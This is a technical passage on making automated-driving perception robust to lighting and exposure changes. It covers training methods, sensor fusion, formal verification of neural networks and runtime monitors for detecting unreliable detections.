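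A camera needs an exposure of about 11 ms to catch every pulse from a permitted flickering LED lamp. In daylight, the main part of a split pixel might fill in 0.11 ms, but a part that is 100 times less sensitive can collect light for the full 11 ms. This long exposure causes motion blur. If the car turns at 20 degrees per second and the camera has 32 pixels per degree, the scene smears by 7 pixels, almost a third of the width of a pedestrian 40 metres away. It is therefore useful to measure detection of pedestrians during turns as well as detection of traffic lights.

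### Raw input and jointly tuned processing

An image signal processor prepares images for people to look at, which may remove information a detector could use. Denoising, for example, can erase fine structure in dark areas. Giving the detector raw data avoids this loss. However, according to *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), simply retraining an ordinary detector on raw images usually lowers its accuracy, because raw values are crowded into a narrow range, especially at night, and the detector's pretrained weights come from processed images.

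Results in *RAWild* support this. With a ResNet50 backbone, a common feature extractor, plain raw input scored 30.4 on the ROD driving data set, and images from the default processor scored 41.8. Two methods that adapt the processing to the detector scored 34.4 and 39.5, better than plain raw input but worse than the default.

On LOD, a set of low-light images, whether the default processor or raw input scores higher depends on how closely a box has to match the labelled object. The default processor leads by 58.8 to 57.1 when the required overlap is 50%, but raw input leads by 37.1 to 35.5 when it is 75%. *RAW-Adapter* also reports an advantage for raw input on LOD, so neither form of input is better in general.

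With raw input, the network also has to cope with much of the variation in exposure and colour that the processor normally corrects. In *RAWild*'s test of detectors with plain raw input, accuracy fell sharply once exposure, colour temperature or bit depth moved away from the training settings. The paper's own method applies a tone curve and then local colour corrections, both calculated from the image. To prevent extreme corrections, the local step can multiply a colour channel only by a factor between 0.37 and 2.72.

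Taking the logarithm of raw pixel values is a simple way to reduce sensitivity to exposure. An exposure change multiplies all unsaturated raw values by the same factor, so it adds the same constant to their logarithms. A first layer whose weights add up to zero then cancels that constant exactly. This doesn't work for flare, which adds light instead of multiplying it. In one comparison in *RAW-Adapter*, logarithmic input scored slightly higher than plain raw input in low light (52.2 against 51.3) and under sensor noise (52.2 against 50.5), but far lower when flare was added to low light (40.2 against 47.1).

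Wang and colleagues replace only the detector's first layer. The new layer estimates which areas are bright or dark, then combines features from the green pixels with features from the red and blue ones. This makes sense because green pixels often record more light in dark areas but saturate first in bright ones. They report clear improvements on a varied benchmark, with the strongest results in dark images. However, a layer that depends on brightness might respond differently after a small exposure change, so it needs to be tested on the same exposure ladder as any other detector.

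### Training on altered images

The most direct way to make a network less sensitive to exposure and noise is to train it on images in which both vary. Raw-image simulation can produce these images from recordings that already have labels. Onzon, Mannan and Heide did part of this in 2021 by adding only as much noise as the original camera's images lacked, then varying the noise strength at random. The training has to include both kinds of change, because the classifier that Ford and colleagues trained on noise was no steadier under brightness changes than before.

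A consistency loss also penalises the difference between the outputs for two versions of an image. For a pedestrian's logit z, the training loss becomes

detection loss + λ × [z(x) − z(x′)]²,

where x and x′ are the two versions and λ sets the importance of agreement. If the van lowers the logit from 1.20 to 1.05, the penalty is 0.0225λ. Training reduces it by making the weights respond less to exposure. The network can also reduce the penalty by giving every object a similar score, or by missing the pedestrian in both images, so the detection loss should apply to both. The second image roughly doubles the computing work for each training step. If flips fall but misses rise, λ is too large.

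Adversarial training goes further by searching for the most damaging change to each image and training on the result. When the search can alter every pixel separately, much of the effort goes into patterns that no camera produces. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering* (NeurIPS 2021), Shen, Zheng and colleagues instead searched among ordinary image changes to train a network that predicts a steering angle from one camera image.

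1. Choose nine basic changes: blur, noise, lens distortion, and shifts in red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness.
2. Create altered copies of the training set at many strengths. For each copy, measure the loss in steering accuracy and the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images using features from a pretrained classifier. This puts blur, noise and colour shifts on one scale.
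3. Keep a few strengths of each change, spaced closely where accuracy falls quickly and widely where it falls slowly.
4. Test the current network at all these strengths and, for each of the nine changes, select the strength that gives the lowest accuracy.
5. Train the network on the nine selected sets together with the original images, then repeat the selection.
6. Finish by training on the original images alone, and stop if overall accuracy on original and altered images starts to fall.

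The search needs no gradients through the image changes, so it also works for changes whose gradients are hard to compute, such as lens distortion. An optional branch gives the network the image's frequency content, which improves the results but more than doubles the time per pass through the data.

### What the 87% and 77% mean

Shen and colleagues scored models by the share of predicted steering angles within a tolerance of the correct angle, averaged over six tolerances from 1.5 to 75 degrees. The table shows percentage-point gains on Audi's driving data over the baseline, an Nvidia steering network trained only on clean images. AugMix is an existing method that trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image.

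| Test images | Shen: largest gain | Shen: average gain | AugMix: largest gain | AugMix: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several changes combined | 87.6 | 62.4 | 75.5 | 50.2 |
| Kinds of change absent from training | 77.2 | 32.7 | 73.1 | 27.4 |
| Clean | n/a | 6.0 | n/a | −8.2 |

The 87% and 77% are the largest gains on any one altered data set. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a gain of 87.6 points means that the baseline scored at most 12.4% on that data set, whose changes it had never seen in training. This left a lot of room for improvement. The largest gains are 12 and 4 points higher than with AugMix.

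The averages also overstate how relevant the results are to a passing van. On another data set, SullyChen, the smallest brightness change darkened mid-grey by about 0.06 stops. The baseline's accuracy stayed at about 88%, roughly the same as on clean images, so the new method had no average loss to recover. When the images were darkened by about two-thirds of a stop, the baseline fell to 69% and the new method scored 91%. Individual steering angles may still have varied at the smaller step, but accuracy scores don't measure that variation.

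### Whether the gains carry over

Shen and colleagues took their unseen changes from ImageNet-C: snow, fog, frost, two kinds of blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. On SullyChen, accuracy was 88.4% for changes included in training, 82.9% for unseen ones and 74.6% for several changes combined. Most of the protection therefore carried over to unseen changes, although fog and frost also hide information, and blur was among the nine trained changes. On a small Honda data set, AugMix had a larger maximum gain on unseen changes than their method, 22.2 points against 16.9. With a different steering network on the same data, their method's average gain under combined changes was only 0.7 points.

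The cost in clean accuracy varies more with the method and data than with the general approach:

| Training method | Change in clean accuracy, SullyChen (points) | Average gain on unseen changes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All altered images at once | −0.4 | 7.9 |
| Adversarial changes to feature statistics | −0.7 | 8.2 |
| MaxUp (worst altered copy only) | −7.8 | 5.5 |
| AugMix | −5.2 | 8.9 |
| Shen and colleagues | 2.1 | 13.8 |

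On a larger Honda data set, Shen's method lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy and AugMix lost 11.4, so a gain on clean images is not guaranteed. For object detection with YOLOv4, the average improvement was a modest 3 to 5 points. Adversarial training against pixel patterns appears to help even less with ordinary corruptions. Shen and colleagues quote a comparison from the AugMix paper in which it reduced the average error of four classifiers on altered CIFAR-100 photographs from 55.6% to 55.2%, while AugMix reduced it to 38.3%.

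Lambertenghi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning SegFormer on artificially altered images improves its performance in simulated weather. After fine-tuning, the overlap between its predictions and the correct labels rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog, from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain, and from 0.663 to 0.718 in normal conditions. The fine-tuning images came from a street that the original model had not seen, and the study did not fine-tune a comparison model on unaltered images of that street. Training on the extra street may explain some of the gain, especially in normal conditions.

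The steering network DAVE-2 also completed more test roads after fine-tuning, with failures falling from 12 to 6 in fog and from 11 to 3 under moonlight. But in normal conditions, its sideways drift rose from 2.32% to 5.20% of lane width. This suggests that reducing sensitivity can make steering less steady, although drift was measured only on completed roads, so part of the increase could come from harder roads that the original network failed to complete.

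Driving systems that use large pretrained vision models still need these tests. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, driving policies built on features from such models performed well under large environmental changes. But *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* notes that CLIP vision transformers do poorly under Gaussian noise. A model trained on a vast range of photographs may therefore handle a change of scene but not sensor noise.

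### Limiting the network's gain

Engineers can also limit the gain of each layer directly. After each training update, they estimate the largest factor by which a layer can stretch a difference and scale its weights down if the factor exceeds a limit. If ten layers each have a limit of 1, the whole sequence cannot enlarge any difference. (Standard attention layers need a different design, because their gain has no general upper limit.)

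The limit applies to every direction, including those that distinguish a pedestrian from the background, so it can also keep the model from telling the two apart confidently. In the earlier patch of 10,000 pixels, a brightness change of 0.015 per pixel is a distance of 1.5 (the square root of the summed squared changes). The network's gain has to stay below 0.067 to guarantee that this change moves the logit by no more than 0.10. If a dark coat differs from the wall behind it by 0.1 in every pixel, a distance of 10, the same limit allows the logits for "coat" and "wall" to differ by at most 0.67. If those logits lie evenly around zero, the scores are only 0.58 and 0.42.

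A looser limit can still prevent extreme amplification, and a consistency loss can then reduce the model's sensitivity to changes in exposure and noise in particular. The limit is too strict if the model starts to miss low-contrast pedestrians or its scores cluster near 0.5.

### Smoother scores and temporal filters

Some flips can be prevented after the network has produced its scores. For example, the detector can pass weak detections to the tracker with their scores instead of discarding those below a threshold. The tracker can then use a pedestrian detection scored 0.48 to continue an existing track, even if that score is too low to start a new one.

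Non-maximum suppression can also reduce the scores of overlapping boxes gradually instead of deleting them. One version multiplies the lower score by e^(−2 × overlap²). In the earlier example of two people side by side, where a one-pixel shift deleted one of them, this rule lowers a score of 0.90 to 0.57 before the shift and 0.54 after it, so both people stay above a threshold of 0.5. A duplicate box with a score of 0.90 and an overlap of 0.8 falls to 0.25 and is removed. However, some duplicates with less overlap also stay above the threshold.

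Hysteresis uses a high threshold to report an object and a lower one to drop it. In the earlier example, with a single threshold of 0.75, the pedestrian's logit of 1.20 left a margin of 0.10, or two standard deviations of the noise. If the software drops a reported object only when its score falls below 0.70, the margin grows to 0.35, or seven standard deviations. After the van lowers her logit to 1.05, the margin is still 0.20. Hysteresis doesn't delay the first detection. But it doesn't help if the pedestrian first comes into view while the van is darkening the image, because her score of 0.74 is below the upper threshold. False objects also last longer, so a rise in unnecessary braking may mean that the lower threshold is too low.

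Averaging the logit over four frames halves its noise, which reduces the misses at a threshold of 0.75 from two every three seconds to three or four an hour. It leaves the effect of a lasting exposure shift almost unchanged, because the shift affects all four frames alike. Averaging also delays new detections. If someone steps out from behind the van and her logit jumps from −3 to 2, the four-frame average is 0.75 after three frames, below the 1.10 needed for detection. She is detected in the fourth frame.

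Those three extra frames take 0.1 seconds at 30 frames per second, and a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres in that time. On a dry road, a car that would otherwise have just stopped in front of her hits her at about 10 mph. Hysteresis is therefore a better default for pedestrians than averaging, with extra confirmation reserved for hard braking at long range, where the delay matters less.

### Lidar, radar and learned fusion

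Changes in camera exposure don't affect lidar or radar, which send out their own signals. However, lidar loses weak returns in bright sun, fog and rain, and receives less light from a dark coat. Radar works in darkness and most fog and measures closing speed directly, but it has coarse angular resolution and can't always separate a standing person from nearby metal.

How much a second sensor helps depends on whether it misses the same people as the first. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 4% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent and the car accepts a detection from either sensor, it misses 0.16%. But small or partly hidden people are hard for both sensors to detect. If the lidar misses half of the people the camera misses, the combined miss rate is 2%, more than 12 times higher.

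The rule for combining detections matters just as much. Accepting a detection from either sensor nearly doubles the number of false objects if each sensor produces them equally often. Requiring both sensors to agree removes most false objects but raises the miss rate to 7.8% if their misses are independent. Under that rule, if the camera's output flips from a detection to a miss, the system loses the pedestrian even when the lidar detects her.

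Learned fusion can have the same fault without any explicit rule. Suppose the network has learned to combine the two sensors' logits as

z = 0.8 × camera + 0.2 × lidar,

because the camera was usually more informative in training. With a camera logit of 2 and a lidar logit of 1.5, z is 1.9 and the score is 0.87. If glare takes the camera logit to −2, z falls to −1.3 and the score to 0.21. The lidar alone would have scored 0.82, so the fused system has passed on the camera's error. Real fusion networks combine thousands of features, but the same thing can happen. Blanking one sensor at random during training teaches the network to use the other, usually at some cost to accuracy when both work well.

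### Cameras alone or mixed sensors

The best argument for using only cameras is that they can provide far more training data. They are cheap enough to fit to every car, so a large fleet can record rare light and weather that a few test vehicles would never encounter. Using only cameras also avoids having to resolve disagreements between camera and lidar or keep the two aligned. Cars need cameras anyway to read signs and traffic lights. Supporters add that raw sensor data contains detail that isn't visible in a processed image, which is related to Tesla's claim about counting photons.

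The evidence for this argument is mixed. The raw-image results show that raw data contains some usable extra information, but an ordinary detector may do worse with it than with processed images. More data should help with rare conditions, although CMA-Search found narrow lighting failures even when the training images covered the whole range evenly. The IIHS night tests give the camera-only side some support. The Subaru Forester, which avoided the dummy in almost every trial, detects pedestrians with two forward cameras and no forward radar. The Honda and Mazda, which hit the dummy in most trials, combine a camera with radar. Three cars are too few to settle the dispute, but they show that adding radar doesn't ensure better braking.

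The argument for mixed sensors is that their failures have different physical causes. Training cannot recover a pedestrian from saturated pixels, but a lidar may still receive her reflection. The flashing emergency lights that disrupted all four camera detectors in Feldman and colleagues' tests would have little direct effect on radar. These are strong reasons to expect the sensors to fail somewhat independently, but the software that interprets their data can still fail. In Pham and colleagues' tests, moving lidar points by 2 cm changed which obstacles the detectors reported. In the Uber crash, radar and lidar had detected the woman in time, but the software misjudged her path.

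When a passing van changes the lighting, a camera-only system can be good enough in principle, because the pedestrian is still in the image and a steadier model can find her. Better training cannot replace the advantage of mixed sensors in blinding glare. Engineers can measure how much a particular car benefits from its other sensors by replaying a drive with altered camera images and unchanged lidar and radar data. If the fused output flips almost as often as the camera's output alone, the other sensors are giving the pedestrian little protection.

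## Proving that no change within a stated range alters the output

Testing an image at a series of exposures can miss a change in the model's output between two of them, no matter how many are tested. A proof covers every exposure in a stated range, but it holds for only one image and one trained model, so a new frame or a retrained network needs a new proof.

Sotoudeh and Thakur give an example of sampling missing a change in a network's output. They studied head-on approaches at varying distances using ACAS Xu, a network that tells an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Within one range of distances, every sampled point produced the advice "weak left". Their exact analysis found a smaller range inside it where the advice changes to "strong left".

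### Exact answers along a line

An exposure change scales all raw pixel values by the same factor, so every exposure between the original frame and a darker copy lies on the straight line between them in the space of images. Along that line, the output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, with pieces that meet where a unit switches on or off.

These breakpoints are easy to calculate. If a unit's input is q for the original frame and r for the darker copy, and the two have opposite signs, the unit switches at

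q ÷ (q − r)

of the way along the line.

Suppose a tiny network has two units, A and B, and a copy of an image is 0.2 stops darker than the original. As the image darkens, the input to A falls from 0.3 to −0.7, so A switches off 30% of the way through the change. The input to B rises from −0.4 to 0.6, so B switches on 40% of the way through. The pedestrian's logit is 1.05 + 0.5A + B, where A and B are the units' outputs, and the detector reports her only if the logit is at least 1.10.

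| Share of the way to the darker copy | A | B | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.65 |

The lowest point of a chain of straight segments is always at a breakpoint or an end, so these four rows are enough to check every exposure in the range. The detector misses the pedestrian when the frame is between about 0.04 and 0.09 stops darker. A test in steps of 0.1 stops would give logits of 1.20, 1.17 and 1.65, and the detector would find her every time.

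In a deeper network, the inputs to the second layer are linear within each segment, so the engineer can repeat the calculation for each layer up to the output. With d units in each of l layers, the number of segments can grow roughly as d to the power of l. In practice, most units never switch along the line, and Sotoudeh and Thakur often needed only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

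The method requires piecewise-linear layers, which excludes the softmax in a transformer's attention layers. A smooth tone curve in the image signal processor can also bend the line of input images, so the engineer has to approximate the curve with short straight pieces and allow for the error. The main restriction is that a line has only one parameter. Varying exposure and colour temperature together gives a surface, and a grid of lines across it leaves the points between the lines unchecked.

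### Interval bounds and why they loosen

If every pixel can vary independently by up to one grey level, each unit that might be on or off doubles the number of cases to check, so 30 such units give about a billion. Computing interval bounds avoids this, because it requires only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity in the network. For a weighted sum, the lower bound combines the lower bounds of inputs with positive weights and the upper bounds of inputs with negative weights. The true output always lies within the final interval, so if the lower bound of the pedestrian's logit is above the threshold, no change within the range can push the logit below it.

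But intervals don't record which values rise and fall together. Suppose a unit subtracts a wall's brightness from a coat's, and a lighting change moves both from 0.9 to 1.1. The difference stays at zero, but its interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes a similar loss at each ReLU, where the bounds discard the relation between the unit's input and output.

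The next layer starts from these wider intervals, and the calculation in effect applies the worst-case gain at every layer. If every unit subtracts one such value from another and stays switched on, the width doubles at each layer and is about 1,000 times larger after ten layers, even if the true output does not change.

The bounds can also start out too wide. In the earlier sum over 10,000 pixels, letting each pixel vary separately allows the sum to shift ten times as far as a uniform brightness change of the same size would shift it. A proof about the van's effect should therefore make brightness the input and have the network's first layer compute the pixels from it.

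Tighter methods keep some of the relations that intervals lose. DeepPoly carries linear formulas through the network alongside the intervals. α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of those formulas by gradient descent, which is slower. If the bounds are still too loose, branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases, such as a unit being on or off, and bounds each case separately.

Training can also make a network easier to verify, but may reduce its accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for classifiers trained this way on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. One network classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, and its answers were provably correct for 66.0% of images under any change of up to two grey levels per pixel. For changes of up to eight grey levels, the figures for a network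 of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%.

### Certificates from noisy copies

Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's internal structure. The engineer adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. As *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, this voting classifier gives the same answer for every image within a certain distance of the original. If the winning class has probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, that radius is at least

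σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

the same expression that Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to the nearest error across a flat boundary. For the voting classifier it is a guarantee, whatever the shape of the original network's boundary.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. A one-megapixel colour image has 3 million values, and changing each by the same amount e gives a distance of e × √3,000,000, or about 1,732e. The guarantee therefore covers a uniform change of only 0.00034, less than a tenth of one 8-bit level. The van's brightness change of a tenth of a stop, about 0.015 per value, is roughly 45 times larger. The noise in the copies has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, which makes distant pedestrians hard to recognise.

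*TSS* (2020) instead draws random contrast and brightness values, applies them to the image and takes a vote over the model's outputs. Contrast here multiplies every pixel by a factor, much as exposure does. *TSS* can certify a whole rectangle of contrast and brightness values by checking only two of its corners.

For changes in exposure alone, the radius formula gives the certified range in stops. If the random exposures have a standard deviation of 0.1 stops and the winning answer has a probability of 0.99, the certified range is 0.23 stops in either direction. This is more than twice the van's effect and does not depend on the image's resolution. The calculation assumes that a change in exposure only multiplies every pixel value by the same factor, so it does not cover saturated pixels or the extra shot noise of a shorter exposure.

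Both kinds of smoothing estimate p from a limited number of copies. To show with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99, the engineer needs 688 copies that all agree. Doing this at 30 frames per second would take more than 20,000 network runs each second. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster on image classifiers, but a speedup of that size would still leave about 2,000 runs each second. The guarantee also applies only to the voting model, so it doesn't cover a car that runs the detector once per frame.

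### What a detector adds

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer, a detector gives a list of boxes whose length and order can change with the noise. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) treated everything from the network to non-maximum suppression as a black box and smoothed its final output. They sorted the boxes by position or score and grouped them by class or image region, so that a dog detected in only some noisy copies would not affect the result for a car.

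For each edge of a box, the method takes the median over the copies instead of the mean. If the detector places a pedestrian's left edge at pixel 400 in 95 copies and at 1,000 in five, the mean is 430 but the median is still 400. The certificate uses other percentiles of the same results to bound the median. With σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.36, the value in the paper's examples, the median must stay between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. A missing box counts as infinitely far away, so the certificate fails if the detector misses the pedestrian in more than about 7.5% of copies.

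The last step converts the bounds on the edges into a minimum overlap. Suppose a pedestrian's correct box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and each edge can move by up to 6 pixels. The worst case is a box of 28 by 88, which has an overlap of 0.62 with the correct box, so she still counts as found if the required overlap is 0.5. *VerifIoU* (2024) does a similar calculation with interval bounds instead of noisy copies.

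The radius of 0.36 is again small for an image. Spread evenly over a 640 by 480 colour picture, it changes each value by about a tenth of a grey level. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) describe certified defences for detectors as still at an early stage, and name box matching, suppression and the prediction of box edges as the obstacles. Their own detector limits the gain of the layers that assign classes but not of those that place the boxes, so they report better results under attack but no certificate.

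### How large a network can be verified

The 2026 competition shows what exact tools and bounds can now do. The table gives the best result by any tool on the benchmarks that are closest to driving or largest.

| Network | Input values that can vary | Cases proved | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small YOLO detector | 8,112 | 66 | 0 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO, for traffic signs | 2 | 11 | 28 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 |
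| Traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 |
| VGG16 photograph classifier | Up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 |

The 66 proofs for the small YOLO detector cover 91.7% of the cases attempted, with a time limit that averaged at most five minutes per case. However, the detector's input is only 52 by 52 pixels, and a one-megapixel colour frame has about 370 times as many values. The developers also replaced YOLOv2's main network with a much smaller one and trained it to resist attacks. The proofs establish that at least one raw box still finds the object with enough confidence, but they don't cover non-maximum suppression, which later discards some of those boxes.

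Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 cases for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, though some of those cases change only a single pixel. No tool proved any case for the Collins Aerospace network, which has 1.8 million parameters but an input closer in size to a camera frame.

The traffic-sign classifiers store most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save computing power. In the 45 cases, every pixel can change by 1 to 15 grey levels, and each case has a limit of 480 seconds. According to *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023), the scoring tool that year found 18 failures and no proofs. Three years later, the best tool found 36 failures and still no proofs, leaving nine cases open.

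Proofs for transformers are possible only on a very small scale. The competition used two vision transformers with two or three layers, tiny images and changes of one grey level. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 cases within 100 seconds each, while another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. ACT's score needs independent confirmation because Ladner and colleagues caution that this benchmark may not expose false proofs, and ten of ACT's answers elsewhere were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

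The verification tools have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner had one. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the car's computer rounds its results, so when an output is very close to the threshold, the network in the car may give a different answer from the one proved. Engineers who compress the network to 8-bit weights for the car's chip have to verify the compressed version.

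Reducing the number of inputs is probably the most promising way to verify driving models. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) verifies controllers under brightness changes using an input about 600 times smaller than the image, but the proof covers only images that the smaller input can describe. For full-sized detectors such as YOLOX, *ROSAR* (2024) called formal verification infeasible in most cases, and the 2026 results give little reason to revise that assessment.

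### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the changes that the engineer has specified. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) point out that limits on pixel changes can capture noise, hue and brightness but describe shadows and changes of viewpoint poorly. They extended verification to camera movement around flat objects such as traffic signs. A proof that covers only exposure changes leaves out moving shadow edges, lens flare from headlamps and flickering LED signs. The stated range can also be too small to matter. In one competition benchmark, tools proved 93 of 100 cases for an indoor camera, but the camera movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

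A proof of stability doesn't help if the detector already misses the pedestrian in the original frame, and neither does a flip rate of zero. The property being proved has to require a correct detection, as it does in the YOLO benchmark.

The certificate also doesn't carry over to frames the car hasn't recorded yet. An hour of driving at 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames, and a pedestrian's size and position change slightly from one to the next. Proofs for 920 out of 1,000 recorded frames hold only for those 920, so any claim about a future drive is statistical. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calibrates a faster substitute for the certificate and limits how often, on average, it wrongly approves an input, but this gives up the guarantee for any individual frame.

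## Detecting unreliable perception while the car is driving

Tests and proofs cover frames engineers already have. For new frames on the road, a car can use a runtime monitor, software that runs alongside the perception model and estimates whether its current output is reliable. If the estimate is too low, the monitor triggers a fallback, such as warning the driver, slowing the car or switching to a simpler system. The monitor's designer has to decide what to measure, what value should trigger an alarm, and how early the alarm has to come.

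### A warning budget at motorway speed

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and its driver, who isn't steering, needs 5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and take control. The car covers 150 metres in that time. The monitor may also need a second of consistent evidence before it sounds the alarm, and the driver still has to brake. The braking distance below comes from the NIST formula for dry asphalt.

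| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor confirms the problem | 1 s | 30 m |
| Driver takes over | 5 s | 150 m |
| Car brakes to a stop | 4.1 s | 62 m |
| Total | 10.1 s | 242 m |

If low sun blinds a car's camera 100 metres from a stationary vehicle, the car reaches that vehicle in 3.3 seconds, before the driver has taken over. Even a monitor that is always right and needs no time to confirm the problem would be too late if it raised the alarm only when the camera lost its view. To leave enough room, it would have to detect the first signs of trouble 4.7 seconds earlier.

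Fog often thickens gradually, which gives a monitor some time, but glare after a bend can appear within a few frames. The car could predict some of that glare from a map, the time of day and the position of the sun.

It also helps if the car slows down while the driver responds. Braking gently at 3 m/s² from the moment of the alarm slows the car to 15 m/s in 5 seconds and shortens the total distance from 242 to 158 metres. Braking hard at once would stop it within 62 metres of the alarm, but every false alarm would then cause an emergency stop on a motorway.

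A good monitor is of little use if the fallback controller it triggers is weak. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analysed 30 failed episodes and found that detection was late or absent in only nine. It attributes the other 21 mainly to a fallback controller that could not recover, particularly in dense traffic. The faults were in the car's planned mission, not its perception, so the proportions may differ for missed pedestrians.

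False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. Suppose visibility becomes dangerously poor ten times in 100 hours of driving, and the monitor detects 95% of these episodes but raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary minutes. It would produce about 60 false alarms and nine or ten correct warnings. A driver who gets six false warnings out of every seven will probably respond more slowly to the next one.

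### Five kinds of check

| Check | What it compares | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | Brightness, contrast and blur against fixed limits | Fog, a dirty lens, glare across much of the frame | A small exposure change |
| Out-of-distribution score | The network's internal values against those for familiar images | Unfamiliar scenes | A familiar scene close to a threshold |
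| Model disagreement | Outputs of several models | Errors specific to one model | Objects that every model misses |
| Frame-to-frame consistency | New detections against recent ones | Flicker and sudden losses | An object the model has never detected |
| Cross-sensor check | Camera detections against lidar or radar | Objects that only one sensor misses | Objects that both sensors miss |

Image-quality checks need little computation, are easy to explain, and can raise an alarm before the model makes an error. But because they measure only the image, they also raise alarms in fog that the model handles well. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) takes a related approach, learning human-readable rules that describe the conditions in which a perception component is untrustworthy. The paper recommends continued monitoring on the road because the classifier behind the rules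 is often less than 100% accurate.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, because they can all miss the same object. The five detectors did this in one of the NIST stop-sign runs. Cross-sensor checks are less prone to shared errors, but they require a second sensor that can detect the same objects.

Different checks miss different things, so it makes sense to combine them. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) uses one monitor to check the system's function and another to detect anomalies. When they detect danger, it either reconfigures the system or carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

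### How well a current monitor detects misses

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested whether a lidar detector's internal values can be used to detect when it has missed something. The detector was CenterPoint, run on nuScenes, a data set of 20-second drives with two labelled frames per second. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed at least one road user within 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 (15%) were errors.

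For each channel of the selected layers, the monitor computes the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network then uses these statistics from four successive frames to estimate whether the detector has missed an object in the current one. The monitor leaves the detector unchanged, and the network takes about 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to extract the statistics.

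The study's main metric, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen error frame receives a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. The monitor achieved 0.704 with four frames and 0.686 with one, so the additional frames helped a little. An out-of-distribution score, based on the distance to the 50 most similar error-free training frames, achieved 0.617.

A monitor that raised an alarm when the detector's highest confidence score was low did worse than guessing, at 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that this is because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, and the highest of many scores is usually high. The detector may also draw no box around a pedestrian it misses, which leaves the monitor no score to check.

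The next table gives the false-alarm rates of the best version. The last column follows from the numbers of error and correct frames.

| Error frames detected | Correct frames with a false alarm | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

Random alarms would be correct 15% of the time, so a driver learns almost nothing from an alarm at the 95% setting. Even the 50% setting produces nearly 30 false alarms per minute of error-free frames, although many would be consecutive and a driver might experience them as one long alarm.

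These rates may be optimistic because the alarm thresholds in the table were set using the test frames. With a threshold fixed at 0.5, the alarm detected 66% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across three training runs that differed only in random seed. Engineers would therefore need to recalibrate the threshold after each retraining.

Yatbaz and colleagues also tried to predict errors in later frames, using a version of the monitor that scored 0.692 for the current frame. It scored 0.697 at half a second ahead, 0.687 at 1.5 seconds and 0.668 at 2.5 seconds. The last score doesn't mean the monitor gives 2.5 seconds of warning before an error starts, because it can predict a later error by detecting one that has already begun, such as a parked car that the detector keeps missing. Even a true warning of 2.5 seconds would cover only half of the 5-second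 handover.

Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a low-compute supplement to other evidence, not as a safety mechanism in its own right. That is a fair reading of the results, but they cover only one lidar detector on one data set, and a camera monitor might perform differently.

### Why a confident error can pass the checks

When the white van causes the camera to shorten its exposure by a tenth of a stop and the pedestrian's score falls from 0.52 to 0.48, the frame is still sharp, well exposed and no noisier than usual. An image-quality check has to allow much larger changes, because exposure can vary by several stops on a normal drive. A check that raised an alarm at a tenth of a stop would do so for almost every passing van.

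An out-of-distribution score is unlikely to help either, since the training data includes city streets at dusk. Statistics taken over the whole frame also dilute a local change. If values are similar across a layer's feature map, and the pedestrian covers a thousandth of it, halving the values there lowers the layer's average by only about 0.05%. The objects still detected can have high confidence scores, with the van at 0.98.

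A frame-to-frame consistency check can catch a missed pedestrian only if the tracker has already confirmed her. The check can then detect that her box has disappeared even though nothing is hiding her.

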